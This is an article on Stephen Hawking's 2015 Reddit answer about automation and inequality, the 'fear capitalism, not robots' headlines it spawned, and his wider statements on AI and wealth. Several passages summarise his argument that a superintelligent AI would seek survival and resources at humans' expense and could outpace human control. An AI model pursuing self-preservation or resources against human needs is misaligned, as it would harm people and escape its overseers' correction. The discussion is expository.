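# Stephen Hawking and the headline "fear capitalism, not robots"

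## What Hawking was asked and what he answered in October 2015

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge. He showed that black holes have a temperature and give off radiation, and the university's *Professor Stephen Hawking 1942* (2018) also credits him with bringing difficult science to a wide public through his books. In October 2015 he answered a question on the discussion site Reddit about machines taking people's jobs. News sites turned his three-sentence answer into the headline that people should fear capitalism, not robots, which circulated again when he died in March 2018.

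His opinions on artificial intelligence (AI) were already news by then. In a December 2014 interview, reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The next month he, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and many researchers signed an open letter that asked scientists to weigh the benefits of AI against its risks.

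### How the session worked

In a Reddit "Ask Me Anything", or AMA, users put questions to a guest. It is usually a live event of about an hour, according to *Got a question for Stephen Hawking?* in The Christian Science Monitor. Hawking could not work that way. Motor neurone disease had almost completely paralysed him, and he wrote about 15 words a minute by picking them from a scrolling computer screen, according to the news agency UPI (2015).

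The moderators of r/science, Reddit's science forum, therefore split the session in two. Users posted questions from 27 July to 4 August 2015 and voted for the ones they liked. Hawking then chose which to answer and wrote his replies in his free time over the following weeks, and the moderators promised to paste them into the forum. His partners were the magazine Wired and the telecoms company Nokia, which were running a campaign called #maketechhuman about the effects of technology on people's lives. Hawking mentioned both the campaign and the open letter in his opening post, which Lachenal reproduced in *Stephen Hawking's Reddit AMA to Focus on Artificial Intelligence*.

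Nokia and WIRED advertised the Reddit AMA as a discussion of AI. Their announcement, *Nokia & WIRED Announce First Ever reddit AMA With Stephen Hawking* (2015), opened with Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race if nobody checked it. The first questions were on the same subject. Darrow (2015), in *Here's your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything*, reported that one user asked whether AI needed an international watchdog like the one for atomic energy, and another asked how Hawking would test whether an AI had reached human level. The thread drew more than 9,000 questions and comments, making it the third-largest AMA in Reddit's history.

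Hawking's answers appeared on Thursday 8 October 2015, though several later reports give a different date. Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking's final Reddit post was an ominous warning* (2018), published on the day he died, put the answer in 2016, as did The Daily Dot. Mic's *Stephen Hawking Says Capitalism Is Way Scarier Than the Robot Takeover* placed the session on 27 July, the day the questions opened. The archived thread, now available in a repost, Hawking and r/Science AMAs (2023), *Science AMA Series*, confirms the October date. The original document inside the repost has an archive date of 8 October 2015, and the moderators tell users in a note that it is "now October" and that the answers have come.

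Sources differ on how many questions Hawking answered. UPI and Quartz's *Stephen Hawking* counted nine, while CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) counted eleven. Six answers dealt with AI. In the others, Hawking named women as the mystery that most intrigued him, told a man who had once seen him at a video rental shop that he did not remember watching *Wayne's World 2* there, and gave his favourite song, his favourite film and the last funny thing he had seen online. The total is nine if those last three count as one question and eleven if they count separately, which probably explains the difference.

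### The question about jobs

One user asked Hawking whether he had thought about technological unemployment, in which automated processes put large numbers of people out of work by doing their jobs faster or more cheaply. The user said some people compared this worry with that of the Luddites, whose revolt had come partly from a belief that machines were costing them their work. (The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s, in protest over pay and conditions among other things.) The user then asked whether Hawking foresaw a world in which people work less because machines do so much of the work, and whether he thought people would always either find work or "manufacture more work to be done".

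The second of these touches an old dispute. John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in his essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), defining it as the unemployment that results when a society finds ways of saving labour faster than it finds new uses for labour. On that definition, machines can destroy any number of jobs without causing lasting unemployment, as long as new kinds of work appear quickly enough. Keynes thought they eventually would, or that people would come to need less work. He called the problem "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected living standards in the advanced countries to rise between four and eight times within a century, with a working week of perhaps fifteen hours. Economists still argue about whether technological unemployment is temporary or permanent, which is what the Reddit user wanted to know.

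### The jobs answer, sentence by sentence

Hawking's reply (the "jobs answer" from here on) has three sentences and sixty-one words, and would have taken him about four minutes to write. The physicist Max Tegmark posted the fullest copy of the session's AI answers four days later for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Hawking sat on its scientific advisory board. The jobs answer in Tegmark (2015), *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, matches the versions in Mic, Business Insider and Inverse, so there is no real doubt about the wording.

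Hawking's answer begins with the condition "If machines produce everything we need". This describes an economy in which machines make all the necessities of life, not just one in which they have taken some jobs, or even a great many. In that economy, he says, the outcome will depend on "how things are distributed". The user had asked about work, and Hawking replied about income. He does not explain the change of subject, but the likely reason is that most people now get their share of what an economy produces by earning wages. If machines did all the producing, few people would have wages to live on, and people would need some way other than the labour market to divide what was produced.

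Several early reports left out this condition. Wired put out a press release on the day of the answers, Nokia and WIRED's *Stephen Hawking Answers Questions About The Future Of Technology* (2015), and its excerpt starts at "The outcome will depend". The release also reworded the question to be about machines taking "all of our jobs", a phrase the user had not written. CNN and Quartz both ran the same shortened answer, which very likely came from the release, since CNN's version of another question matches the release word for word. Without its first clause, the answer reads as a forecast about automation in general, including the kind already under way in 2015.

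The second sentence describes two possible outcomes. Everyone can have "a life of luxurious leisure" if people share the wealth that the machines produce, or "most people can end up miserably poor if the machine-owners successfully lobby ...". Hawking writes "can" both times and doesn't say how likely either outcome is.

Politics decides which outcome occurs. The machines are equally productive in both, so poverty in the second would not come from a shortage of goods. Hawking also assumes that the wealth goes first to the machines' owners, since otherwise there would be nothing to *re*distribute. The owners could therefore cause mass poverty just by lobbying successfully against redistribution, without seizing anything. His sentence implies that sharing the wealth would be enough to prevent this, and it does not call for taking the machines from their owners.

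Keynes also expected an age of leisure and abundance, but he thought it would arrive gradually, with more and more people escaping want as output grew. In Hawking's answer, however much the machines produce, the general public benefits only if the machines' owners lose the political argument over sharing the wealth.

Hawking's last sentence is about the present: "So far, the trend seems to be toward the second option ..." He hedges the first half with "so far" and "seems", but not the causal claim that technology is driving inequality up. He names no country, period or measure, and cites no evidence.

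The claim also fits only loosely with the sentence before it, which warned of mass poverty brought about by lobbying. The claim treats inequality brought about by technology as the sign of that danger. But inequality can grow while hardly anyone becomes miserably poor, if the rich gain faster than everybody else, and technology might widen the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers without any lobbying by owners. Hawking may well have thought the two were connected, with technology enriching the owners and the owners then using their money to protect their wealth, but he didn't have room to say so in three sentences.

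### What the answer leaves out

As written, Hawking's answer criticizes owners who block redistribution. It does not use the word "capitalism", but "machine-owners" points to private ownership of the means of production, so a reader has some basis for seeing a criticism of capitalism there.

Hawking does not compare inequality with any danger from AI itself or rank one fear above another, and the user had not asked him to. He also proposes no policy. He mentions redistribution only as something the machine owners would lobby against, and he says nothing about taxes, public ownership or a basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work). Mic discussed basic income and progressive taxation directly after quoting him, so a quick reader could easily take those ideas for his.

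Everything in Hawking's answer before the final sentence is conditional. He does not predict full automation or give a date for it.

Mic observed that Hawking "didn't answer directly", which is a fair description of how he handled the user's own two questions. He partly answered the first, since people would work less in a life of leisure, but that life comes only in the happier outcome. He did not answer the second, about whether people would go on finding or inventing work, and he did not mention the Luddites. There is little to infer from these omissions, because he wrote at 15 words a minute and had good reason to leave things out. Another user in the same session asked him for two books that everyone should read, and Tegmark's copy shows no reply.

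### The other answers about AI

The remaining five AI answers are about what a very capable AI might do. Hawking addressed the first to a teacher of AI who complained of having the same "Terminator Conversation" with every class. The teacher thought that the real danger was ordinary software unpredictability and that the press was wrongly presenting Hawking as a believer in "evil AI". Hawking agreed that the "media often misrepresent what is actually said". He wrote this before the headlines about capitalism appeared, so he was not commenting on the later coverage of his jobs answer, but it shows that he already felt misreported on AI.

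He then told the teacher that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". A superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals differed from their own. He compared this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but drowns them by flooding a valley that has an anthill in it. He said humanity should avoid being put in the ants' position.

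A recent graduate in AI and cognitive science asked Hawking whether his warnings concerned current technology or the distant future. Hawking replied that they concerned the distant future, but he would not say how distant. He said AI researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, and he told readers to distrust anyone who was sure that it would or wouldn't come in their lifetime. He thought its arrival would probably be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". Working out how to make such systems beneficial might take decades, so he wanted the research to begin at once rather than "the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

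One user asked whether a creature could ever be more intelligent than its creator, and where to draw the line. Hawking thought it was clearly possible, since humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors and Einstein was smarter than his parents. He drew the line at the point where an AI becomes better than people at designing AI, because it could then improve itself repeatedly without human help. The result might be an "intelligence explosion", ending in machines further above humans in intelligence than humans are above snails.

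Two users asked what an AI would want. One of them, a biologist, objected that living things compete for resources because billions of years of natural selection have shaped them to reproduce, and an AI would have no such history. Hawking agreed that people should not assume an AI would want what evolved creatures want, and said a designed AI could in principle have any goal. He still thought competition likely. Drawing on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, he said an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever its final goal, because both would improve its chances of reaching that goal. This, he said, "can cause problems for humans whose resources get taken away." He gave the other user the same reply almost word for word.

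In this argument, people lose their resources to the AI itself. In the jobs answer, the machines do what their owners want, and most people are left poor because the owners keep the proceeds. Hawking described both dangers in the same session and did not say which he thought was greater.

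## How the answer became a headline about capitalism

By 9 October 2015, the day after Hawking's answers appeared, news sites disagreed about what he had warned against. The World Economic Forum, Quartz and The Independent wrote about inequality. City A.M., a London business newspaper, blamed wealthy owners. Mic and the British magazine Shortlist named capitalism. HuffPost and the left-wing American site US Uncut (Sevett, 2015) did too, both under the headline *Stephen Hawking Says We Should Really Be Scared Of Capitalism, Not Robots*. In February 2016, the news site Vox published *Why Stephen Hawking is more afraid of capitalism than robots*, which the Lifeboat Foundation (2016) reposted that month. A user called cstu pasted the Vox text into a fantasy football forum.

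| Outlet | Headline | What the writer added |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | "Technology seems to drive inequality" | Nothing; the jobs answer follows four of the answers about AI |
| Quartz | "Robots aren't just taking our jobs, they're making society more unequal" | Nothing; the opening condition is missing |
| The Independent | Robots could bring everyone wealth and freedom, but "we're more likely to end up poor and unemployed" | A robot tax to pay for a basic income; the opening condition is missing |
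| City A.M. | "It's super-wealthy technology-owners, not robots, that we should really fear" | Owners may be unwilling to share |
| HuffPost | "We Should Really Be Scared Of Capitalism, Not Robots" | "Greedy humans" and a new "bourgeoisie" |
| Sevett (US Uncut) | The same | The "capitalist political system" and "corporate domination" |
| Mic | "Capitalism Is Way Scarier Than the Robot Takeover" | Basic income and taxes, then Hawking's warning about superintelligent AI |
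| Shortlist | "This Is What Scares Stephen Hawking More Than AI" | "Capitalism", corrected in the next line to "technological unemployment" |
| Vox (February 2016) | "Why Stephen Hawking is more afraid of capitalism than robots" | An explicit inference from the answer to the headline |

HuffPost and US Uncut used the same twelve words, so one very probably copied the other. It is unclear which came first. The site Films for Action dates its repost of Sevett's article to 9 October, while HuffPost says only that the session took place "on Thursday".

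Careless cutting of Hawking's answer does not explain the capitalism headlines. HuffPost, US Uncut, Mic and Shortlist printed the jobs answer in full, including its opening condition, so readers could compare it with the headline. Daily Kos (2015) also printed the user's whole question. Quartz and The Independent, which wrote about inequality rather than capitalism, left out the condition and began the answer at "The outcome will depend".

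Two of the articles, from HuffPost and Mic, use the word "capitalism" only in the headline. In the text, HuffPost blamed "greedy humans", and Mic wrote about income inequality, lobbying and corporations. Editors often write the headlines for reporters' stories, so an editor may have added the word.

### "Machine-owners" becomes "capitalism"

City A.M. used "technology-owners", which is close to Hawking's own word. Sevett went much further and told readers that Hawking was "talking about the current capitalist political system and its major players". Sevett also said he had warned about "the end of human rights", a subject Hawking had not raised.

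The headline moves the blame from the owners to capitalism. On Hawking's account, a country could keep private ownership and still spare most of its people from poverty by taxing the owners heavily. If capitalism is the danger, heavy taxes may not be enough, because private ownership is itself part of the problem.

Some writers presented this step as their own reading. ERA (2015), an Australian group, reposted a 19 October economics blog post whose author introduced the reading with "In other words" and attributed the problem to "the capitalist use of machinery". A few months after the session, ALB, a contributor to a socialist forum, checked the headline against the text in *Stephen Hawkins: It is capitalism not robots we need to fear*. ALB conceded that Hawking "doesn't actually use the word capitalism" but maintained that he "does say so in so many words", although that phrase means saying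 something outright, which Hawking had not done.

Other writers attributed this interpretation to Hawking. In November 2015, Open Culture published Josh Jones's *Stephen Hawking Wonders Whether Capitalism or Artificial Intelligence Will Doom the Human Race*, which took the story from HuffPost and made a much bigger claim. Jones called unequal wealth a "separate threat" from misaligned AI, which fits Hawking's answers well. But he also claimed that Hawking had identified capitalism's excesses "as drivers of human decline", and the title made capitalism a possible cause of human extinction. The worst outcome Hawking described in his answer about jobs, though, was that most people could end up miserably poor.

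### "If" becomes "will"

Hawking used the word "if" three times in three sentences. HuffPost reported that he had "predicted that economic inequality will skyrocket as more jobs become automated" while the rich owners of machines "refuse to share". This turned the owners' resistance from a condition into part of a forecast. Sevett likewise wrote that the gap between rich and poor "will continue to grow".

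The headline writers had some excuse, because Hawking's last sentence said that the trend so far seemed to be toward the bad outcome. A reader could fairly conclude that he was pessimistic. The Independent drew roughly that conclusion when it called the bad outcome "more likely". That wording keeps both outcomes open, but Hawking had given no odds, and a trend up to 2015 is not a forecast. The Independent ended by attributing to him the view that everything depended on "the technologists and politicians of tomorrow", though he had mentioned neither group.

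The World Economic Forum, by contrast, made Hawking sound more cautious than he had been. Its headline put "Technology seems to drive inequality" in quotation marks, but he never wrote that sentence. He had used "seems" about the direction of the trend, and the Forum moved it to the causal claim.

### The comparison with robots

The user who questioned Hawking asked about "automated processes", and Hawking answered about "machines". Neither wrote the word "robot", and Hawking said nothing about being afraid. The news sites added the contrast between robots and something worse, probably because he was known for warning about AI. A famous critic of AI who was more worried about something else made a better story than a physicist with an opinion on income distribution. City A.M. reminded its readers that he had warned against AI in the past, and Shortlist opened with his warnings about aliens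 and intelligent computers before announcing that he had a "much more 'normal' fear".

The headline's contrast between capitalism and robots works only if "robots" means machines that take jobs. Those machines are equally productive in Hawking's good and bad outcomes, so it is reasonable to say they were not what worried him in this answer. HuffPost kept to that meaning in its first line, which said that greedy humans, not machines, would cause the "economic robot apocalypse". The word "economic" is easy to miss, and the headline does not limit its claim to economics.

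"Robots" can also mean machines that overpower people, and Hawking's answer about jobs gives no basis for contrasting capitalism with robots in that sense. Mic used that meaning anyway with "Robot Takeover", as did Shortlist with "More Than AI" and a reference to "robotic uprisings". Mic ended its article with Hawking's warning about superintelligent AI from the same session, though it had ranked that danger well below capitalism in its headline.

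Brian Resnick, writing for Vox, was the only journalist to set out the reasoning behind the headline, and he did so in one sentence. He first reported, correctly, that Hawking thought the effect of the machines depends on how people distribute the wealth. He then wrote: "That is, Hawking is more concerned about capitalism than he is about robots." Resnick presented this as a restatement, but it needs two further assumptions. The first is that unequal distribution and capitalism are the same thing. The second is that someone who thinks machines could turn out well or badly must worry less about the machines than about whatever determines the outcome. The second assumption is plausible for machines that only do people's work, but it fails for a superintelligent AI, which might itself determine the outcome. A few lines later, in the copy that cstu posted, Resnick noted in brackets that Hawking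 was "generally ambivalent" about AI and thought it might be the best or worst thing in history, which is hard to reconcile with the headline.

Quartz had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same words, that robots cause inequality. Its headline is closer than Vox's to Hawking's last sentence, where technology drives inequality, but further from the sentence before, where the harm comes from the owners' lobbying. Hawking did not connect the two ideas, so two journalists could each find support for incompatible headlines.

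### The "final" post

Hawking died on 14 March 2018, and Reddit users brought the jobs answer back the same day. In *Here's What Stephen Hawking Said About The Future Of Humanity*, an article for the website Bustle, Peters (2018) found that six of the first ten links on her Reddit front page were about him. One led to the jobs answer, under a title that called it "Stephen Hawking's final Reddit comment". Users had given the comment Reddit Gold, a paid mark of appreciation, six times.

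Brown reported in Inverse that users had shared it on several Reddit forums that morning, including the socialism forum, where it received nearly 7,000 upvotes. The memorial thread on r/science received far more, almost 160,000 by Peters's count.

News sites took up the word "final" and used it more and more loosely. In Business Insider, Price (2018) called the answer Hawking's "last-ever Reddit post". This appears to be right, since Brown identified it as the last comment from the account "Prof-Stephen-Hawking". But the moderators were pasting in the answers for him, so it may be last only because of the order they chose.

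Business Insider and The Daily Dot wrongly dated the answer to 2016, which mattered mainly because it moved the answer closer to Hawking's death. Brown and Peters gave 2015, so the correct year was available at the time. Price was otherwise careful. He wrote that automation "might benefit humanity" or "could instead send inequality skyrocketing", which preserves the choice that HuffPost had left out, and he quoted the jobs answer separately from the warning about AI and the anthill. His headline and opening summary name "capitalism" as the subject of the warning, without comparing it with robots.

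Boing Boing, a technology and culture blog, covered the answer twice. Its October 2015 headline, as recorded in the blog's discussion forum, was that robots could give everyone material abundance "unless rich people hoard all the wealth", and the article did not mention capitalism (Boing Boing, 2015). After Hawking's death, the blog printed the same three sentences under the headline *Stephen Hawking's final words to the internet: robots aren't the problem, capitalism is*, so the change in emphasis was Boing Boing's. According to the later article, the blog found the answer on "Late Stage Capitalism", a Reddit forum hostile to capitalism, which very likely influenced the new headline. A commenter on the 2015 article had already quoted a similar line by the journalist Laurie Penny in the *New Statesman*: "The problem is not technology. The problem is capitalism."

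"Final words to the internet" is false. Boing Boing's first sentence made the narrower claim that this was his last message to a public internet forum, but people who saw only the headline would have thought it was his last public statement. Hawking went on speaking and publishing for more than two years. Price (2016) reported on a column about automation and inequality that Hawking wrote for The Guardian in December 2016. Detrick (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All*, reported that Hawking gave an interview to Wired and a speech about AI at a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2017. His last essays came out in October 2018, seven months after his death. Reisinger (2018), in *'Self-Designed Evolution'*, described an extract from them about genetically engineered superhumans.

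MarketWatch, a financial news site, conflated two of Hawking's answers. In *Stephen Hawking's final Reddit post is going viral over its ominous warning about robots*, its reporter Paul (2018) wrote that Hawking expected doom from "rising inequality fueled by increasingly smart robots". As evidence she quoted his remark about "humans whose resources get taken away", but that remark was about an AI taking the resources, not about inequality between people. Later in the article, Paul quoted the jobs answer and linked it to "automated luxury communism", a proposal for sharing the output of automated industry that the writer Aaron Bastani would soon publish as a book. Within days of Hawking's death, MarketWatch was presenting his last Reddit post as a warning about robots, while another outlet was using it as proof that robots were not the problem.

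Opponents of the message also accepted the political reading. On 20 March 2018 the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group, published *Stephen Hawking's Final Warning*, a reply to the exchange, which it said had "gone viral". In it, the economist Barry Brownstein suggested that Hawking might have expected seizing entrepreneurs' wealth to produce a "luxury communist paradise". Hawking's answer about jobs mentions redistribution but not seizing wealth.

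### From headline to obituary

Some obituary writers presented the headline's view of capitalism as Hawking's own. In an obituary that appeared on Informed Comment as *Renowned Physicist, Social Activist Stephen Hawking Dead at 76* (2018), the broadcaster teleSUR wrote that he was "also critical of capitalism" and cited only his answer about jobs as evidence.

The progressive news site Common Dreams was more emphatic. Its article *Stephen Hawking, Who Brought Cosmology to the Masses and Championed Progressive Causes* called him "a vehement critic of capitalism's excesses" who had warned that inequality "would skyrocket as more jobs become automated". Apart from "would", the wording of that warning matches HuffPost's 2015 sentence. Common Dreams very probably took its summary from HuffPost, although it also quoted Hawking's whole answer and gave the right year. The next day the Australian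 newspaper Green Left repeated the "vehement critic" line. Nothing in the jobs answer is vehement, and at least one other newsroom had now repeated HuffPost's "will", as "would", in describing Hawking's convictions.

The Real News Network went furthest. In a video obituary, Ben Norton said that Hawking's final Reddit post had warned against "the dangers of capitalism, and the endless inequalities it creates". Norton then quoted only the middle sentence of the answer. He left out the condition that machines produce everything and the closing sentence, in which Hawking says technology is driving inequality. Without that closing sentence, a listener had no way to notice that Norton had replaced technology with capitalism as the cause. The same script contains better evidence of Hawking's politics, a quotation in which he objects to private profit in the British health service.

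Later coverage applied the "final" label to other statements by Hawking. LADbible, a British entertainment site, used it for his BBC interview of December 2014 in *Stephen Hawking shared final warning for humanity shortly before he died*, although he gave that interview ten months before the jobs answer and more than three years before his death. Bored Panda returned to the same interview in *Stephen Hawking's 2014 Warning About AI Resurfaces*, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly. The article began with people's fears for their jobs, but it quoted Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race.

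## What Hawking said elsewhere about wealth and extinction, 2014 to 2018

Hawking's three sentences on Reddit do not show whether he feared inequality more than AI or whether he was against capitalism, though the headline "We Should Really Be Scared Of Capitalism, Not Robots" suggests both. He wrote and spoke about AI, money and politics many times between 2014 and his death, and those statements are much better evidence of what he believed.

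### Who controls AI, and whether anyone can

Hawking had separated the two dangers well before the Reddit user asked him about jobs. On 1 May 2014 The Independent published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which he had written with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They sorted the effects of AI by when they expected them. In the near term they worried about weapons that choose their own targets. In the medium term they thought AI might bring "both great wealth and great dislocation", a point they took from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Further ahead they imagined machines that could redesign themselves repeatedly, until the machines outwitted financial markets and political leaders and built weapons nobody could understand.

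The short-term impact of AI, they wrote, "depends on who controls it", while the long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Hawking's answer about jobs concerns the first question, and his warnings that advanced AI could end or replace humanity concern the second.

The four scientists listed the dangers in order of time and did not say which was worst. They gave the economy one sentence and the more distant danger, highly intelligent machines, far more space. They opened by saying that dismissing such machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". If the space they gave each danger reflects how much it worried them, they worried more about the machines than about the economy, the opposite of the headline.

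Hawking's most widely reported extinction warning came that December, when the BBC asked him about an upgrade to the system he used to communicate, which contained a simple form of AI. He said such primitive forms had been very useful, but he feared a machine that could match or surpass people. He said it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". The BBC's reporter also mentioned fears that machines will destroy millions of jobs, but Hawking did not raise that subject.

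The open letter he signed in January 2015 was milder. In his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, Hawking (2018) wrote that the Future of Life Institute drafted it to get AI researchers to pay more attention to safety, and that the signatories wanted to inform the public without alarming it. He said the letter called for research on preventing AI's potential problems while keeping its benefits, which he thought might include an end to disease and poverty. He mentioned no comparison between AI and inequality.

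### After the Reddit session

In May 2016, ITV News asked Hawking to name the greatest threat to the world. According to Quartz, he answered that climate change would be more catastrophic than anything except an asteroid collision. He named neither inequality nor AI, which suggests that the earlier question about jobs had not changed his mind about what to fear most.

In October 2016 Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies where AI may lead. In his speech, which the centre published as *LCFI Launch* (2016), he said that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilization and could also be the last. He listed several dangers without ranking them: autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many", great disruption to the economy and, in the future, an AI whose will conflicts with ours.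 The phrase about the few and the many is close to his Reddit answer about jobs but much harsher, because it describes a small group using AI to oppress everyone else rather than owners doing harm by lobbying.

Six weeks later, Hawking wrote about inequality at greater length in a Guardian column, *This is the most dangerous time for our planet* (2016). Britain had just voted to leave the European Union and the United States had elected Donald Trump, and he wanted other members of the elite to take the voters' economic fears seriously. He wrote that automation had already "decimated" factory jobs and that AI would probably extend the losses deep into the middle classes, sparing only the most caring, creative or supervisory work. This would make inequality widen faster. He added that the internet lets very small groups of people "make enormous profits while employing very few people". In the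 jobs answer, he had blamed technology for rising inequality without explaining how. Here he described how it concentrates income without any lobbying by the owners.

Hawking used "most dangerous time" in the title because people now had the technology to destroy the planet but no means yet of leaving it. He thought climate change, overpopulation and epidemic disease all required people to work together, but inequality was dividing them. In his account, poor people saw the lives of the rich on their phones and moved to find something better, and the arrival of migrants undermined tolerance and helped populist politicians. In *Hawking on existential risk, inequality, and humility* (2016), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge group he advised, described the column as being about risks to the survival of the species.

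So Hawking did eventually connect inequality with human survival, though indirectly. This gives some support to Josh Jones's claim in Open Culture that Hawking saw unequal wealth as a driver of human decline, although Jones made the claim a year before the column appeared. The column doesn't support the headline's comparison, because Hawking says nothing in it about AI escaping human control. When Rob Price reported on the column in *This will be the impact of automation and AI on jobs*, he kept the two subjects apart, writing that Hawking's earlier concerns about AI had been "for a different reason".

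In March 2017 Hawking told The Times that aggression, an instinct that had helped people survive in the past, could also threaten the human race now that technology had advanced so quickly (Abramson, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally 'Destroy Us All'*).

Hawking spoke about AI again in early November 2017, twice within about a week. Emily Price reported in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that he told Wired AI would eventually outperform people and become a new form of life, able to improve and copy itself, and that it might replace humanity. Then, at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon, he said that creating effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilization, "Or the worst. We just don't know" (quoted in Detrick).

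The fact-checking site Snopes (2023) reprinted another part of the Lisbon speech, in which Hawking reused his Cambridge list almost unchanged. In Lisbon he said that AI "could" bring great disruption to the economy, where in 2016 he had said "will". A change of one verb in a reused speech is weak evidence, but it certainly doesn't suggest that he was growing more alarmed about the economy than about AI itself.

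### The last book

Hawking's colleagues, family and estate finished *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* after he died, drawing on his archive of speeches, interviews and essays, so much of the chapter on AI repeats earlier material. His 2014 sentence about who controls AI and whether anyone can reappears almost word for word, as does the comparison with ants from the Reddit session. Hawking had refused to give a date on Reddit, but in the book he thought computers would probably overtake humans in intelligence within the next hundred years if they kept doubling in speed and memory every eighteen months.

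The book changes the 2014 sentence about the economy. Instead of perhaps bringing great wealth and great dislocation, AI may automate people's jobs "to bring both great prosperity and equality". Taken at face value, this forecast is far more optimistic than the jobs answer, and someone who believed it would not fear inequality more than AI. The wording may be a mistake, since "both" would more naturally join a good thing and a bad one, and an editor could easily have dropped the "in" from "inequality".

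The book's editing is also a reason not to rely on individual words. In the final chapter, Hawking says that people cannot know whether AI will help them infinitely or whether they will be "ignored by it and sidelined, or conceivably destroyed by it". The BBC's December 2014 article attributes the same words to Rollo Carpenter, a chatbot developer whom the reporter quoted for a less gloomy view.

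Elsewhere in the AI chapter, Hawking comes close to answering the question he had passed over on Reddit, about whether people would always find more work to do. He recalls that when he was young, technology seemed to promise everyone more leisure, but says that "the more we can do, the busier we become". He is describing the past, not an economy in which machines produce everything, so this does not contradict the life of luxurious leisure in his answer about jobs.

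The book also contains his plainest rankings of threats. He calls nuclear war "still probably the greatest threat to humanity at the present time". Asked for the biggest threat to the future of the planet, he names an asteroid collision, with runaway climate change as the more immediate danger. These answers are not entirely consistent, and they seem to depend a good deal on how the question was worded. He does not put inequality or AI first in any of them.

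Hawking did not rank inequality and AI against each other in any of his statements from these years. He came closest when he said, as he often did, that AI would be either the best or the worst thing in human history. He did not describe inequality that way. But the two are hard to separate in his remarks, because in Lisbon he included the oppression of the many by the few among the dangers that could make AI the worst event in history.

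### Why he could hold both fears

Hawking could hold both worries because they rest on different assumptions about the machines. The economic worry is about who benefits from machines that do what their owners want. The extinction warnings concern machines that pursue their own goals, in which case who owns them matters very little.

If a country gave every citizen an equal share in all its machines, it would remove the danger described in Hawking's answer about jobs. But if a superintelligent AI then pursued a goal that conflicted with human needs, and took land and energy to achieve it, all the citizens would lose those resources, and their equal shares would not protect them.

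Suppose engineers could make every AI perfectly obedient. The extinction warnings would no longer apply, at least as Hawking explained them, but an owner who wanted to keep all the wealth could use the AI to help with the lobbying. Obedience could even make things worse for everyone else, because an elite that replaced human workers and soldiers with machines would no longer have to worry about refusal. Hawking's remark about new ways for the few to oppress the many fits this case well, though he did not spell out the reasoning.

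The headline's "more" is also ambiguous. Inequality was the nearer danger for Hawking, because in 2015 he thought the trend toward it was already under way, while he was uncertain when superintelligent AI would arrive. Extinction is the worse outcome, because people who are miserably poor are still alive and can change their politics. He gave no odds for either. One could reasonably say that he saw inequality as the more pressing problem, but his own words don't support any further comparison.

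### Was Hawking against capitalism?

The Guardian column is the best evidence that he was. In it, Hawking blamed the financial crash on the greed of a few people in finance, who collect huge rewards while everyone else pays for their mistakes. He told world leaders that they had "failed and are failing the many". With resources gathering in fewer and fewer hands, he wrote, "we are going to have to learn to share far more than at present", and he wanted society to support people financially while they retrained. This goes well beyond his answer about jobs, which proposed no policy.

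Hawking's firmest objection to private profit concerned health care. In 2017 he argued that profit-making in Britain's National Health Service pushes up the cost of treatment, and that the country should protect the service from privatization. The Real News Network quoted him on this subject in its obituary. Many people who accept private business elsewhere hold the same view of hospitals.

Hawking also worried about "the control that big corporations have over information", in a passage from the Wired interview that dryriver (2017), a user of the technology site Slashdot, quoted in *I Fear AI May Replace Humans Altogether*. He said companies would always promote stories that flattered them and suppress the rest. He compared the result with *Pravda* and *Izvestia*, the official newspapers of the Soviet Union, which is an unusual comparison for an opponent of capitalism to make because it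 likens corporations to a communist state.

Hawking supported the Labour Party all his life. That places him on the left of British politics, but Labour governments have taxed and regulated private business without trying to abolish it. In 2017 he told The Times that Jeremy Corbyn, who led the party from its left wing, was a disaster as leader, but that many of his policies were sound. He objected that Corbyn had let people portray him as an extremist, so the criticism is weaker evidence of Hawking's moderation than it may seem.

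Other statements count more clearly against the label. Right after describing the enormous profits of internet companies in the Guardian column, Hawking wrote, "This is inevitable, it is progress, but it is also socially destructive." Someone who considers a development inevitable and calls it progress may well want to repair the damage, but is unlikely to be calling for an end to the system that produced it. In his book, Hawking similarly remarks that the Soviet Union "didn't work very well", and he expects the present world order to have a future, though a very different one.

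He was also happy to work with rich investors. In 2016 he and Yuri Milner, a billionaire technology investor, launched Breakthrough Starshot, a research programme that aims to send tiny probes to the star system Alpha Centauri. The partnership alone is weak evidence of his views on capitalism, since a critic of capitalism can accept a billionaire's help. But Hawking also wrote that scientists like him should join "innovative commercial entrepreneurs" in promoting space travel, and he looked forward to the first private astronauts.

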